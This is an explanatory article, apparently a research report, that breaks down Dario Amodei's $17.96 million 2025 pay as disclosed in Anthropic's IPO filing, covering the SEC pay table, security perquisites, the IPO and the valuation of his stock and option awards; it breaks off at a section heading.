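# Dario Amodei's $18 million pay for 2025, as disclosed in Anthropic's IPO filing

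## The Reuters report and the IPO filing behind it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, received $18 million in total compensation for 2025. Echo Wang, Ross Kerber and Isla Binnie of Reuters reported the figure in an exclusive on October 6, 2026, after seeing a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. KSL in Utah also ran the story, as *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. The reporters ranked Amodei's pay in the middle among chief executives of major technology firms, above that of the heads of Alphabet and Amazon and below that of the heads of Oracle and Nvidia.

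Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders include Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

### From confidential draft to public filing

A private company in the United States has no general duty to publish what it pays its executives. Once it decides to sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus, which investors use to judge the shares. SEC rules require the prospectus to cover the company's business, risks and accounts, as well as the pay of its senior executives for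 the last completed year, which is 2025 for a company that went public in November 2026.

The first version of an S-1 is often confidential. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft to the SEC. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and said the offering would depend on market conditions. SEC staff review a draft and send comment letters, and the company revises the draft in response. PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, estimated that comment letters could add 60 to 90 days to the review if Anthropic's S-1 left questions open.

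Outsiders do not normally see these drafts, but Reuters reporters saw one. It was probably later than the June 1 draft, because it included a pay rise that took effect in July.

Anthropic (2026) filed the S-1 publicly on October 26, 20 days after the Reuters story. Until then readers had no document against which to check the $18 million figure Reuters reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the price range and number of shares blank, and its cover carries a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The company could not sell any shares until the SEC declared the statement effective. In *Anthropic files for its IPO*, Primack (2026) took the filing date as a sign that trading could begin before Thanksgiving, and it began a week before the holiday.

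### What Reuters reported

Reuters did not give dollar amounts for the parts of Amodei's total, but described it as weighted heavily towards stock and "other" compensation. Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million, also mostly in stock and option awards. Most of the difference between the siblings' pay comes from the cost of protecting them. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, earned $720,250. Anthropic granted Rao options to buy 1.4 million shares when Rao joined in 2024, and Rao exercised options worth $385,285 in 2025.

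Reuters also reported that Anthropic doubled each Amodei's annual salary to $1.4 million in July 2026, and that its board granted both of them restricted stock units that year. Some of that stock depends on their staying at the company and some on the IPO.

An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment on the figures, so the story relied on the draft filing alone. Reuters found no description in the draft of how much of the company the founders owned, which usually matters far more for a founder than a year's pay. Courtney Yu, director of research at the executive pay data firm Equilar, told Reuters that the picture might change once Amodei's full ownership was known.

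### Salary, options and restricted stock units

The Reuters story mentions salary, which is paid in cash, and two forms of pay whose value depends on the share price, stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. An RSU is a promise to give the holder a share, at no charge, once certain conditions are met. An award vests when its conditions are met and it belongs to the holder.

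Suppose a company pays an engineer a $100,000 salary and grants 300 RSUs and options on 1,000 shares at an exercise price of $10. Both awards vest in four equal yearly parts. After one year, the engineer can exercise 250 options and receives 75 shares from the RSUs.

- If the share price is then $25, the engineer can pay $2,500 for shares worth $6,250, a gain of $3,750. The 75 shares from the RSUs are worth $1,875.
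- If the share price is $8, nobody would pay $10 to exercise the options. The 75 shares are still worth $600.

An engineer who quits at that point keeps the vested quarter and loses the rest. The salary is $100,000 in either case.

RSUs at a private company often carry a further condition, that employees receive the shares only once there is a market to sell them in, because otherwise they may owe tax and have no cash to pay it. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the Amodeis' RSUs begin to pay out only once Anthropic is public, and then in quarterly installments over several years, provided the Amodeis are still at the company.

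An award vests over the few years after the company grants it, and the holder may exercise it later still. The SEC's pay table counts the award once, in the year of the grant, at its estimated value on the grant date. Rao's large option grant came in 2024, so neither the grant nor the exercise of some options in 2025 adds to the 2025 total. That is probably why the table lists less than $1 million for Rao, the finance chief, and more than $16 million for each of the two Amodeis, who received awards in 2025.

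### What the public filing confirmed and added

The public S-1 confirmed the Reuters report. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*, cites the filing's exact total of $17,958,298, which Reuters had rounded to $18 million. Salary accounts for $654,167 and "other compensation", mostly personal security, for $4,010,641. The remaining $13.3 million or so is the estimated value of stock and option awards.

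Readers could now also see the size of the 2026 awards that Reuters had described only in general terms. Gerut reports that Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million RSUs in February, and another 537,000 RSUs in July. These awards are part of 2026 pay and are not included in the $17,958,298, although much of the coverage presents the two side by side.

The filing also fills the gap in the draft with a table of share ownership, from which Lichtenberg calculated that each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. It sets out the company's policy of paying all seven equally, but readers can check this only for the Amodeis. Anthropic doesn't count the other five as executive officers, and the pay tables leave them out.

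### Errors in the coverage

Other outlets retold the Reuters story on the day it appeared, without access to the draft, and several mistakes entered on the way.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year* (The News International, 2026) includes a salary of $1.4 million in its summary of the 2025 package. Amodei's salary was doubled to that amount in July 2026, and in 2025 it was less than half as much. The article also calls the prospectus "newly unveiled", although it would not become public for almost three weeks.

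In *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, Stanciuc (2026) correctly noted that the filing was not public. However, Stanciuc called Amodei's whole package his "salary", though salary made up only 3.6% of it, and compared the package with the $627.5 million that Oracle's co-chief executive Clayton Magouyrk earned. Stanciuc also described as salary the $720,250 that Reuters said Rao "earned".

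The error about Anthropic's valuation started with Reuters. Its story cited the prospectus for the claim that an IPO could value the company at more than $2 trillion, and Stanciuc repeated this more firmly, "as stated in the prospectus". Lichtenberg went through the public S-1 and found that the figure "appears nowhere in the prospectus"; it came from Wall Street estimates in the press. Reuters had read an earlier version, which Lichtenberg's check doesn't cover. But Anthropic had set no price in June and still left the price blank in late October, so a draft in between is unlikely to have contained a valuation.

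This slip affects how the pay looks. Yu told Reuters that $18 million seemed "on the lower end for a company valued at $2 trillion", but the price Anthropic later set valued the company at about a quarter less than that.

### The price and the first weeks of trading

The SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18. The same day, Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares, nearly all of them new shares sold by the company, at $83.00 each. The price was above the range Anthropic had given investors and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026).

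Trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Within about half an hour the shares had fallen close to $97, and they closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). The main US indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

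The offering's size is given as either $81.3 billion or about $93.5 billion, depending on whether the total includes extra shares bought by the banks that ran the sale. The lower figure, from Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), covers 980 million shares. The banks used their full option to buy another 147 million at the offer price, bringing the total that Anthropic (2026) reported when the offering closed on November 20 to 1.127 billion shares. In a separate private sale, business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

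The share price has swung widely since. In the last week of November it fell below the $83 offer price, to a low of $73.85 according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), from the automated news digest AiSeek. By Thursday, December 3, it had recovered its losses and reached a record, according to the German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). On the morning of December 4 it touched $124.17, then dropped within minutes of the opening to $114.44, down 5.45% from the previous close, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. That implies a close of about $121 on December 3. If $83 a share meant $1.5 trillion, then $121 means roughly $2.2 trillion, so the market reached the valuation that Reuters had attributed to the prospectus two months after the story.

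## What makes up the $17.96 million

Dario Amodei's reported pay of $17,958,298 is the total from a table that the SEC designed. Anthropic calculated it by adding his 2025 salary, the estimated value of that year's stock and option awards, and the cost of benefits such as bodyguards. The salary, $654,167, is the only part he certainly received in cash.

### The SEC's pay table

The table follows Item 402 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose besides their accounts. Item 402 applies to a company's "named executive officers". *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says these are everyone who served as chief executive or chief financial officer during the year and the three best-paid other executive officers. They also include up to two people who would have ranked in that top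 three but stepped down before the year ended.

Small companies, and newer ones with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, may disclose pay for fewer executives and in less detail. Anthropic didn't check the box for either category on the cover of its S-1, so it had to follow the full disclosure rule.

The main table is the summary compensation table. For each named executive officer, the company fills in these columns:

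- Salary: the base pay the executive earned during the year.
- Bonus: cash the company pays at its own discretion or has guaranteed, such as a signing bonus.
- Stock awards: the grant-date fair value of RSUs and other stock the company granted that year. This is an accounting estimate of what an award was worth on the day of the grant.
- Option awards: the same estimate for stock options.
- Non-equity incentive plan compensation: cash the executive earned by meeting targets the company had set in advance.
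- Change in pension value: growth in a traditional pension, plus any unusually high interest on pay the executive has deferred.
- All other compensation: whatever is left, including perks, tax reimbursements, insurance premiums, severance and company payments into retirement savings.
- Total: the sum of the other columns, or the executive's reported total compensation.

These columns measure different things. The salary column covers one year's work. The two equity columns count an award all at once, even though it vests over several years. Perks are counted at their cost to the company, regardless of their value to the executive. A company that spends $1 million on guards adds $1 million to the executive's total, even if the executive would never have hired them.

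The filing gives Amodei's pay only for 2025, so readers can't compare it with earlier years. Companies that have been public for some time show three years of pay for each executive, but Anthropic, as a newcomer, had to show only one.

### Amodei's total, part by part

Dina checked the total, the salary, the "other compensation" and the cost of security and flights against the filing. Subtraction gives the rest.

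| Part of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 | 3.6% |
| Stock and option awards (by subtraction) | $13,293,490 | 74.0% |
| Other compensation | $4,010,641 | 22.3% |
| of which personal security | $2,745,874 | 15.3% |
| of which personal flights | $97,055 | 0.5% |
| of which remainder (by subtraction) | $1,167,712 | 6.5% |
| Total | $17,958,298 | 100% |

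Amodei's 2025 salary was a little less than $700,000, the annual rate before Anthropic doubled it to $1.4 million in July 2026. The $700,000 rate probably took effect partway through 2025 or after the year ended.

The award figure matches Gerut's report that each sibling received a salary "plus stock and options the filing values at about $13 million combined". "Combined" must refer to the stock and the options, not the two siblings' pay, because half of $13 million would bring Dario Amodei's total to only about $11.2 million.

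None of the coverage divides Anthropic's $13.3 million estimate for the awards between stock and options. The split would be useful to know because options are riskier than stock.

Amodei probably received no bonus. None of the coverage mentions one, and in the Reuters story that KSL carried, Anthropic described its executive pay as a mix of salary, equity awards and other benefits. Because Gerut's "about $13 million" is rounded, a modest bonus is still possible, in which case the awards would be slightly smaller than the table above shows.

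### The other compensation

Security accounts for a little over two-thirds of Amodei's other compensation. Bilin Lin of Fortune reported from the filing that the money paid for personal protection, home surveillance and private cars with drivers. Lin's article, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (2026), also notes that the board approved protection for the Amodeis' families. Personal trips by private aircraft, which Anthropic said the security programme required, cost $97,055.

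That leaves $1,167,712, more than Amodei's salary, and neither Dina nor Lin explains it. A footnote to Anthropic's table should. Once an executive's perks total $10,000, SEC rules require the company to name each kind. It must also state the amount of any perk that exceeds $25,000 or 10% of the executive's total perks, whichever is greater. For Amodei, that 10% is between $284,000 and $401,000, so Anthropic would have had to state the amount of a single $1.17 million perk. If the money was something other than a perk, such as a tax reimbursement, the company had to identify and quantify any item above $10,000. Press coverage has not reported what the footnote contains.

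Daniela Amodei's reported total was $16.4 million, about $1.56 million less than her brother's. The two had the same salary and, under the company's equal-pay rule, the same awards, so the whole gap must come from other compensation. Anthropic spent $1,293,629 on her protection, home security and transport, and the coverage mentions no personal flights for her.

| | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Difference |
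| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | none |
| Stock and option awards | about $13.3 million | about $13.3 million | none |
| Security | $2,745,874 | $1,293,629 | $1,452,245 |
| Personal flights | $97,055 | none reported | $97,055 |
| Remainder | about $1.17 million | about $1.16 million | close to none |
| Total | $17,958,298 | about $16.4 million | about $1.56 million |

The amounts for Dario and Daniela Amodei's security and flights differ by $1,549,300, which matches the gap between their total pay to within the rounding of her total. The unexplained remainder is therefore about the same for both siblings, at $1.17 million for him and between $1.11 million and $1.21 million for her.

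An equal sum makes reimbursement for taxes on their security less likely, since Dario's security cost about twice as much as his sister's and his reimbursement should have been roughly twice as large. It looks more like a benefit both received on the same terms, or a fee or tax bill that came with their equal shareholdings. This is an inference from the totals, and it holds only if the siblings' awards were equal.

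### Whether security is pay

The SEC generally counts a bodyguard as part of an executive's pay, under a test from its last full rewrite of the pay rules, in 2006. A benefit is not a perquisite, the formal word for a perk, if it is "integrally and directly related" to the executive's work. Any other benefit is a perquisite if it has a personal aspect, unless all employees can get it on the same terms. This holds even if the company had a good business reason for providing the benefit.

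A work laptop passes the first step, and a guard at a business conference probably does too, but guards at home do not. The SEC gave security at a personal residence and during personal travel as examples of perquisites. It also concluded that personal flights are perquisites even when a company requires its chief executive to fly privately for safety. Amodei's $97,055 in flights fits that description almost exactly.

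Before Anthropic's board approved the spending, a security firm studied the risks to both siblings in 2025. Based on that study and growing media attention, the board found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns" connected with their roles, according to Dina. Under the 2006 test, the cost stays in the pay table as a perquisite despite this finding, but the finding may matter for income tax. A federal tax regulation has very similar wording, about a "bona fide business-oriented security concern". Where such a concern exists and the employer runs a full security programme, certain kinds of protection, chiefly secure transport, count as a working expense, and the employee owes no income tax on them. An independent security study is one way to qualify.

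#### The threats

People at AI companies do face danger, although most of the public evidence is more recent than the spending. Lin collected the cases from 2026, several of them reported by the Wall Street Journal and the San Francisco Standard. In April, a man followed an employee through a badge-controlled entrance into Anthropic's San Francisco lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". The same month, a man who had applied for a job under a false identity allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children. In June, a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol.

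In one case in August, a Claude user claimed in a chat that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and reported the chat to the police. The man later told the Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed.

The most serious attack was on the chief executive of another company, OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home in April. They say he was carrying an anti-AI text that urged readers to murder the industry's leaders and financial backers and gave some of their names and addresses. He denies the charges. Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI executives and data centers between late February and May 2026. The firm sells protection against such threats, and a rise over three months that included the Altman attack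 is weak evidence of a longer trend.

The events of 2026 can't have influenced what Anthropic spent on security in 2025. The evidence for that year is the security study, which is not public, and an undated statement in the filing that "we have experienced threats to employee safety". The Journal reported that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, but the company did not disclose what it spent that year, so we can't tell whether spending jumped in 2025 or stayed about the same. The events of 2026 are more useful for estimating that year's spending. Anthropic also began protecting its finance chief, Krishna Rao, in 2026 and has not disclosed the cost.

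#### A business cost or a personal benefit

The argument for treating security as a business cost is that people threaten Amodei because of what Anthropic does, and he would not need guards in a less prominent job. The company would also suffer if something happened to him. Gerut reported that Anthropic told investors Dario and Daniela Amodei are "critical to setting our strategic direction" and would be "difficult to replace". On this view, guarding them is like insuring a factory. Amodei cannot save the security money or spend it on anything else, so a total that includes it overstates how well the job pays.

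The other argument is that much of this protection is for homes, families and private trips rather than work. Most people pay for their own locks and alarms, and a founder with billions of dollars in stock can afford guards. When the company pays for them, the founder saves that money. Some of the danger also comes from wealth rather than the job. Someone as rich as Amodei would want protection from kidnappers and burglars even after leaving Anthropic.

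The two sides disagree mainly about what Amodei would have done if Anthropic had refused to pay for his guards. If he would have hired the same guards himself, Anthropic saved him $2.75 million, which is a benefit much like salary. If he would have gone without them, the money mostly protected the company's interests. Outsiders can't know which is true, and the answer is probably somewhere in between.

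The case for disclosing this cost holds whatever its purpose, because shareholders bear it and the people who benefit from it run the company. Anthropic's shareholders also have less power to object than usual, so publishing the amount is one of the few checks that outside investors have. According to the cover of the S-1, a company that the seven founders own together holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the directors.

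It makes sense to include security costs in the filing but exclude them when judging how well Anthropic rewards its chief executive. Without the $2,745,874 for security, Dario Amodei's 2025 total is $15,212,424. Without the flights as well, it is $15,115,369, and the same subtractions bring Daniela Amodei's total to about $15.1 million.

### The SEC's plan to loosen the rule

The test for perquisites may soon change. On November 13, 2026, five days before Anthropic priced its IPO, the SEC (2026) proposed the first general overhaul of the pay rules since 2006. At an SEC meeting in June 2025, companies had asked for simpler rules, while investors were more supportive of the existing ones, according to Morrison Foerster. But investors agreed that the tables are repetitive and that an award is hard to follow from grant to payout.

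Two of the changes concern perks directly. A company would have to report them only if they totaled $150,000 or more for an executive, up from $10,000. It would also have more freedom to decide what counts as a perk, as long as the decision was reasonable and in good faith.

Amodei's security bill is far above the new threshold, so the higher limit alone would not keep it out of his reported pay, but the freedom to decide what counts as a perquisite might. A board with an outside study and a formal finding of business-related danger could reasonably argue that at least some of its security spending is not a perquisite. If Anthropic made that case for all of it, Amodei's reported total would fall to about $15.2 million. The flights could then be left out too, because $97,055 is below $150,000, unless the unexplained $1.17 million also consists of perquisites. Leaving these items out would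 carry some legal risk. Morrison Foerster expects SEC comments and lawsuits to focus more on material facts that companies omit, and advises companies to document how they reach such decisions.

The proposal would also limit the named executive officers to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. At Anthropic, that would keep Dario Amodei and Rao in the tables and remove Daniela Amodei, the president. Readers could then no longer compare the siblings' pay to test the company's claim that it pays its founders equally, or see that the unexplained $1.17 million appears in both siblings' pay. Anthropic could still include her voluntarily if it filled in every table for her. Morrison Foerster thinks investors may ask companies to do this for a highly paid president.

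The SEC's proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would replace the four main tables, including the summary compensation table, with three. The first would show what an executive earned in the year, including stock that vested and options exercised. The second would show what the company granted, and the third would show the status of each award.

Under this system, the $13.3 million in Amodei's 2025 pay would move to the table of grants. The table of earnings would show his salary and other compensation, about $4.7 million together, plus any options he exercised and any older stock that vested during the year.

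Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* describes the plan as a cut in what investors learn about pay and perks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed it. In *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026), its senior vice president Mike Flood argued that the present rules are so complex that they often fail to give investors a clear picture. Amodei's figures give some support to each side. The $17.96 million total is confusing because it mixes a salary with share estimates and security bills, but under the new rules companies might be able to leave out the kind of details that explain it.

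For now, the existing rules apply. The SEC will take comments for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Morrison Foerster calculates that if the SEC adopts the new rules in 2027, most companies could first use them in 2028 and would have to use them in 2029. Anthropic's pay report for 2026, due in 2027, should therefore still contain the old table.

### Security bills at Meta and Alphabet

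Anthropic said in the filing that its security measures are comparable to those at other prominent technology companies, but the $2.75 million it spent on Amodei's security is well below what Meta and Alphabet spent on their chief executives. Meta spent about $8.5 million on direct security costs for Mark Zuckerberg in 2025 and gave him a further $14 million allowance to protect himself and his family. That makes about $22.5 million, or $25.1 million with private flights, according to Lin. The lower figure is about eight times what Anthropic spent. Alphabet spent $8.8 million on security for Sundar Pichai, a little over three times Anthropic's figure, and attributed the cost to his "significant public profile", according to the Reuters story on KSL.

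Meta's allowance is a fixed yearly sum, which makes it closer to ordinary pay than the $8.5 million the company spent directly on protection. Counting only direct costs, Zuckerberg's security and Pichai's each cost about three times as much as Amodei's. Anthropic was also private throughout 2025, and its founders were less well known than they are now.

### Krishna Rao's $720,250

Rao, the chief financial officer, has a 2025 total of $720,250, which is $66,083 more than Amodei's salary. That total excludes the options on 1.4 million shares that came with the job, because they were counted in 2024.

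For example, suppose an executive has a salary of $700,000 a year and receives options with an estimated value of $12 million once every four years. The reported total is $12.7 million in the year of the grant and $700,000 in each of the next three, though the average is $3.7 million a year.

An established public company's summary compensation table would show the large grant in the row for an earlier year. Rao's will probably never appear in such a table, because Anthropic did not have to report 2024. The coverage gives only the number of shares in the grant, not their value.

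The current table also leaves out the options worth $385,285 that Rao exercised in 2025. The SEC's proposal would count the gain from exercising them as earnings for the year. If $385,285 is that gain, Rao's 2025 figure would rise to about $1.1 million while Amodei's would fall to around $4.7 million, although the amount each actually received would be the same.

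## How the stock and option awards are valued

Anthropic estimated that Dario Amodei's new stock and options were worth roughly $13.3 million on the day it granted them, about three-quarters of his reported total pay for 2025. Gerut calculated that the same awards would be worth about $330 million if the company were worth $2 trillion. The figures differ because they value the awards at different dates, between which the value of an Anthropic share probably rose more than twentyfold.

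### Four values for the same award

People who say what an award is "worth" may mean any of four things:

- Value at grant: the company's estimate for the pay table, which doesn't change afterwards.
- Value at vesting: the market value of the shares on the day they vest. For an option, it is the share price minus the exercise price.
- Value on exercise or sale: the gain when the holder exercises an option, or the cash from selling shares.
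- Value at today's price: what the award would bring at the current share price, even if it has not vested.

Suppose an executive receives 1,000 RSUs and 1,000 options with an exercise price of $5 when a share is worth $5. The share price is $25 when the awards vest and $83 when the executive exercises the options and sells all the shares. It later reaches $121. The $5 and $25 prices are invented, while $83 is Anthropic's IPO price and $121 is its approximate share price on December 3, 2026.

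| | Share price | 1,000 RSUs | 1,000 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At grant | $5 | $5,000 | $2,960 |
| At vesting | $25 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| On exercise and sale | $83 | $83,000 | $78,000 |
| At the later price, if the executive had sold nothing | $121 | $121,000 | $116,000 |

The pay table would show $7,960 for these awards, the sum of the first row. It would show the same amount if the share price had fallen to $2, or if the executive had quit before anything vested.

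### Grant-date fair value

US accounting rules treat a stock award as a cost of employing someone. Under Topic 718, the rule for such awards, a company estimates the award's fair value on the grant date, when the board has approved the award and both sides know its main terms. The company doesn't revise that estimate if the share price moves. In its accounts, it spreads the cost over the vesting period, whereas the pay table shows the full amount at once.

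The company values RSUs by multiplying the share price by the number of units. It makes no deduction for the chance that the holder will leave before the units vest.

Options are harder to value. Someone who can buy a $5 share for $5 gains nothing by doing so today. But the option is still worth something, because the holder profits if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. Companies usually estimate this value with a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. For a share that pays no dividends, it is:

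C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the value of one option. The inputs are:

- S, the share price on the grant date.
- K, the exercise price, which companies normally set equal to S.
- T, the number of years until the holder is likely to exercise. Options often last ten years, but companies commonly assume about six.
- r, the interest rate on US government debt over the same period.
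- σ, the volatility, or how much the share price swings in a typical year.

N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The first half of the formula is roughly the value today of the share the holder may receive, and the second half is roughly the value today of the exercise price the holder may pay.

This example assumes that S and K are both $5, T is six years, r is 4% and σ is 60%. The coverage does not report Anthropic's assumptions, so these values are only illustrative.

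1. σ√T is 0.60 × 2.449, or 1.470.
2. d₁ is (0.04 + 0.18) × 6 / 1.470, or 0.898. The term ln(S/K) is zero because S equals K.
3. d₂ is 0.898 − 1.470, or −0.572.
4. N(d₁) is 0.815 and N(d₂) is 0.284.
5. e^(−rT) is 0.787.
6. C is 5 × 0.815 − 5 × 0.787 × 0.284, or about $2.96.

The option is therefore worth 59% of the share price. Its value depends heavily on volatility, rising from $2.26 at 40% to $3.55 at 80%. A private company has no trading record from which to measure volatility, so it normally uses figures from similar public companies. Anthropic had no close public match in 2025, because OpenAI was also private and Google's AI work is part of a much larger business.

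The formula contains no forecast of the company's success. It assumes that returns follow a bell curve, which at 60% volatility implies a chance of only about 1 in 20,000 that a $5 share will reach $83 within 20 months. Young technology companies don't follow that curve closely. Many fail and a few grow enormously, and the award values in the pay tables of those few look strange afterwards.

### The price of a share without a market

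Both calculations need a share price, and before the IPO there was, as Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1, no public market for the stock. A private company in this position usually hires an independent appraiser to value its common stock, the kind employees receive. The result is called a 409A valuation, after a section of the tax code that penalizes employees whose options have an exercise price below the share's fair value. The work usually has three steps:

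1. The appraiser estimates the value of the whole company from its latest funding round, the prices of similar public companies or its expected cash flows.
2. The appraiser divides that value between preferred stock, which outside investors buy, and common stock.
3. The appraiser takes a discount off the common stock because its holders cannot easily sell it. The discount is often between 10% and 30%.

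Preferred stock is worth more than common stock because it comes with extra rights. The main one is usually a liquidation preference, the right to get money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes. For example, an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up, valuing the company at $1 billion. If the start-up later sells for $150 million, the investor takes back the $100 million instead of a 10% share worth $15 million, leaving $50 million for everyone else.

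Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists a 1x liquidation preference for Series H, Anthropic's last big private funding round, in spring 2026. This gave Series H investors the right to take back the money they had invested if the company was sold, instead of a share of the proceeds. The right was worth fairly little. Lichtenberg reports that these investors paid $45.7 billion in total for just under 5% of a company valued at $965 billion. If a buyer had then taken over Anthropic for half that valuation, they could have reclaimed their $45.7 billion rather than accept about $23 billion for their shares, and the other shareholders would have lost about 5% of their proceeds. Any discount on Anthropic's common stock larger than that must have come mainly from the difficulty of selling it.

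This discount largely disappears at an IPO, when preferred stock normally converts into common stock and shareholders get a public market for their shares. Employees who received awards at the discounted price gain from this as well as from the company's growth.

### Anthropic's valuation from 2025 to the IPO

Most of the increase in the value of Amodei's awards came from Anthropic's growth. The company announced a funding round in March 2025 that valued it at $61.5 billion. A round that September valued it at $183 billion, and Fortune (2026) gave the same figure for December. A third round, in February 2026, valued it at $380 billion.

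Anthropic split its common stock 10-for-1 on September 17, 2026, so earlier share prices need to be divided by ten to compare them with later ones. Series H investors had paid $589.01 a share, which Lichtenberg converts to $58.90. The $83 IPO price is 41% higher than that adjusted price. Comparing it with the unadjusted price would wrongly show an 86% fall.

| Date | Event | Company valuation | Price per common share, adjusted for the split |
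| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $61.5 billion | over $3.70 |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $183 billion | over $11 |
| February 2026 | Funding round | $380 billion | over $23 |
| May 2026 | Series H | $965 billion | $58.90 |
| July 2026 | Private trades | $1.2 trillion | about $71 |
| November 18, 2026 | IPO pricing | $1.5 trillion | $83.00 |
| November 20, 2026 | End of first trading week | $1.6 trillion | above $83 |
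| December 3, 2026 | Record close | about $2.2 trillion | about $121 |

The first three prices are the Series H price scaled down in proportion to Anthropic's valuation at the time. The actual prices were higher because Anthropic had fewer shares then. All the prices up to Series H are for preferred stock, so the common stock in Amodei's awards was probably worth less.

The July valuation is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from trades between private investors when almost nobody was willing to sell (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*), and a few trades in a scarce stock can set a price that would not hold for the whole company. In this case, the IPO price was even higher, and it also exceeded the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic had given investors (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The stock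 stayed above $83 through its first two days of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

### What the 2025 awards are worth now

Gerut's $330 million figure is based on a $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic. Lichtenberg estimated from the filing that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares at the end of June, counting options and other claims on stock, so a $2 trillion valuation works out to about $118 a share. At the IPO price of $83, the $330 million would be $232 million.

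Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the IPO and the private sale alongside it, so each share is now a smaller part of the company. Multiplying $330 million by three-quarters, the ratio of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, would therefore give the wrong figure ($248 million).

The $232 million may still be too high, because option holders have to pay the exercise price and Gerut may not have deducted it. Financial coverage often skips this deduction. For instance, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies $83 by all 2.8 billion shares tied to the company's outstanding options and RSUs, and labels the result a gross value.

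The coverage doesn't give the exercise price of Amodei's 2025 options, or the number and date of the awards. But even if the whole $13.3 million was for options, each worth 45% of the share price at grant, exercising them all would cost him only about $30 million. The 2025 awards are therefore worth between roughly $200 million and $232 million at the IPO price.

The true figure is probably near the top of that range. According to Gerut, each founder can now exercise 2,185,400 options, and the founders' holdings match the disclosed grants to the Amodeis almost exactly. The 2026 grant was about 1.4 million options, so if those holdings are the 2025 and 2026 grants combined, the 2025 grant was about 785,000. At $118 a share, $330 million is about 2.8 million shares, and subtracting the 2025 options leaves around 2 million RSUs.

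A share must have been worth about $5.40 for these awards to be worth $13.3 million at grant. Stock would make up about four-fifths of that $13.3 million. The 2025 awards would be worth close to $230 million at $83 a share, and exercising the options would cost only about $4 million.

The $5.40 price is a guess based on rounded numbers, but it lies between the prices implied by the March and September 2025 rounds, so Anthropic probably made the grant in the first half of the year or the summer. The board made its 2026 grant in February, which also suggests a yearly award made early in the year.

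By December 3 the share price was about $121, slightly more than Gerut had assumed. At that price the 2025 awards are worth around $335 million. Amodei would still have to stay at Anthropic until any unvested part vests.

### The 2026 awards

Each sibling's 2026 awards, about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million RSUs, are larger than the 2025 awards. Gerut valued each sibling's 2026 options and RSUs at about $505 million in total, assuming a $2 trillion valuation.

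Multiplying all 4.3 million shares by $118 gives about $512 million, so Gerut seems to have deducted little or nothing for the exercise price. The result also confirms that the numbers are adjusted for the split, because without that adjustment the awards would be worth more than $5 billion each.

At $83 a share, the RSUs are worth $244 million. The options would add $116 million if they cost nothing to exercise, or $74 million with an exercise price of $30, which would be high for a grant made when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Each sibling's 2026 awards were therefore worth about $320 million to $360 million at the IPO price.

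#### The conditions

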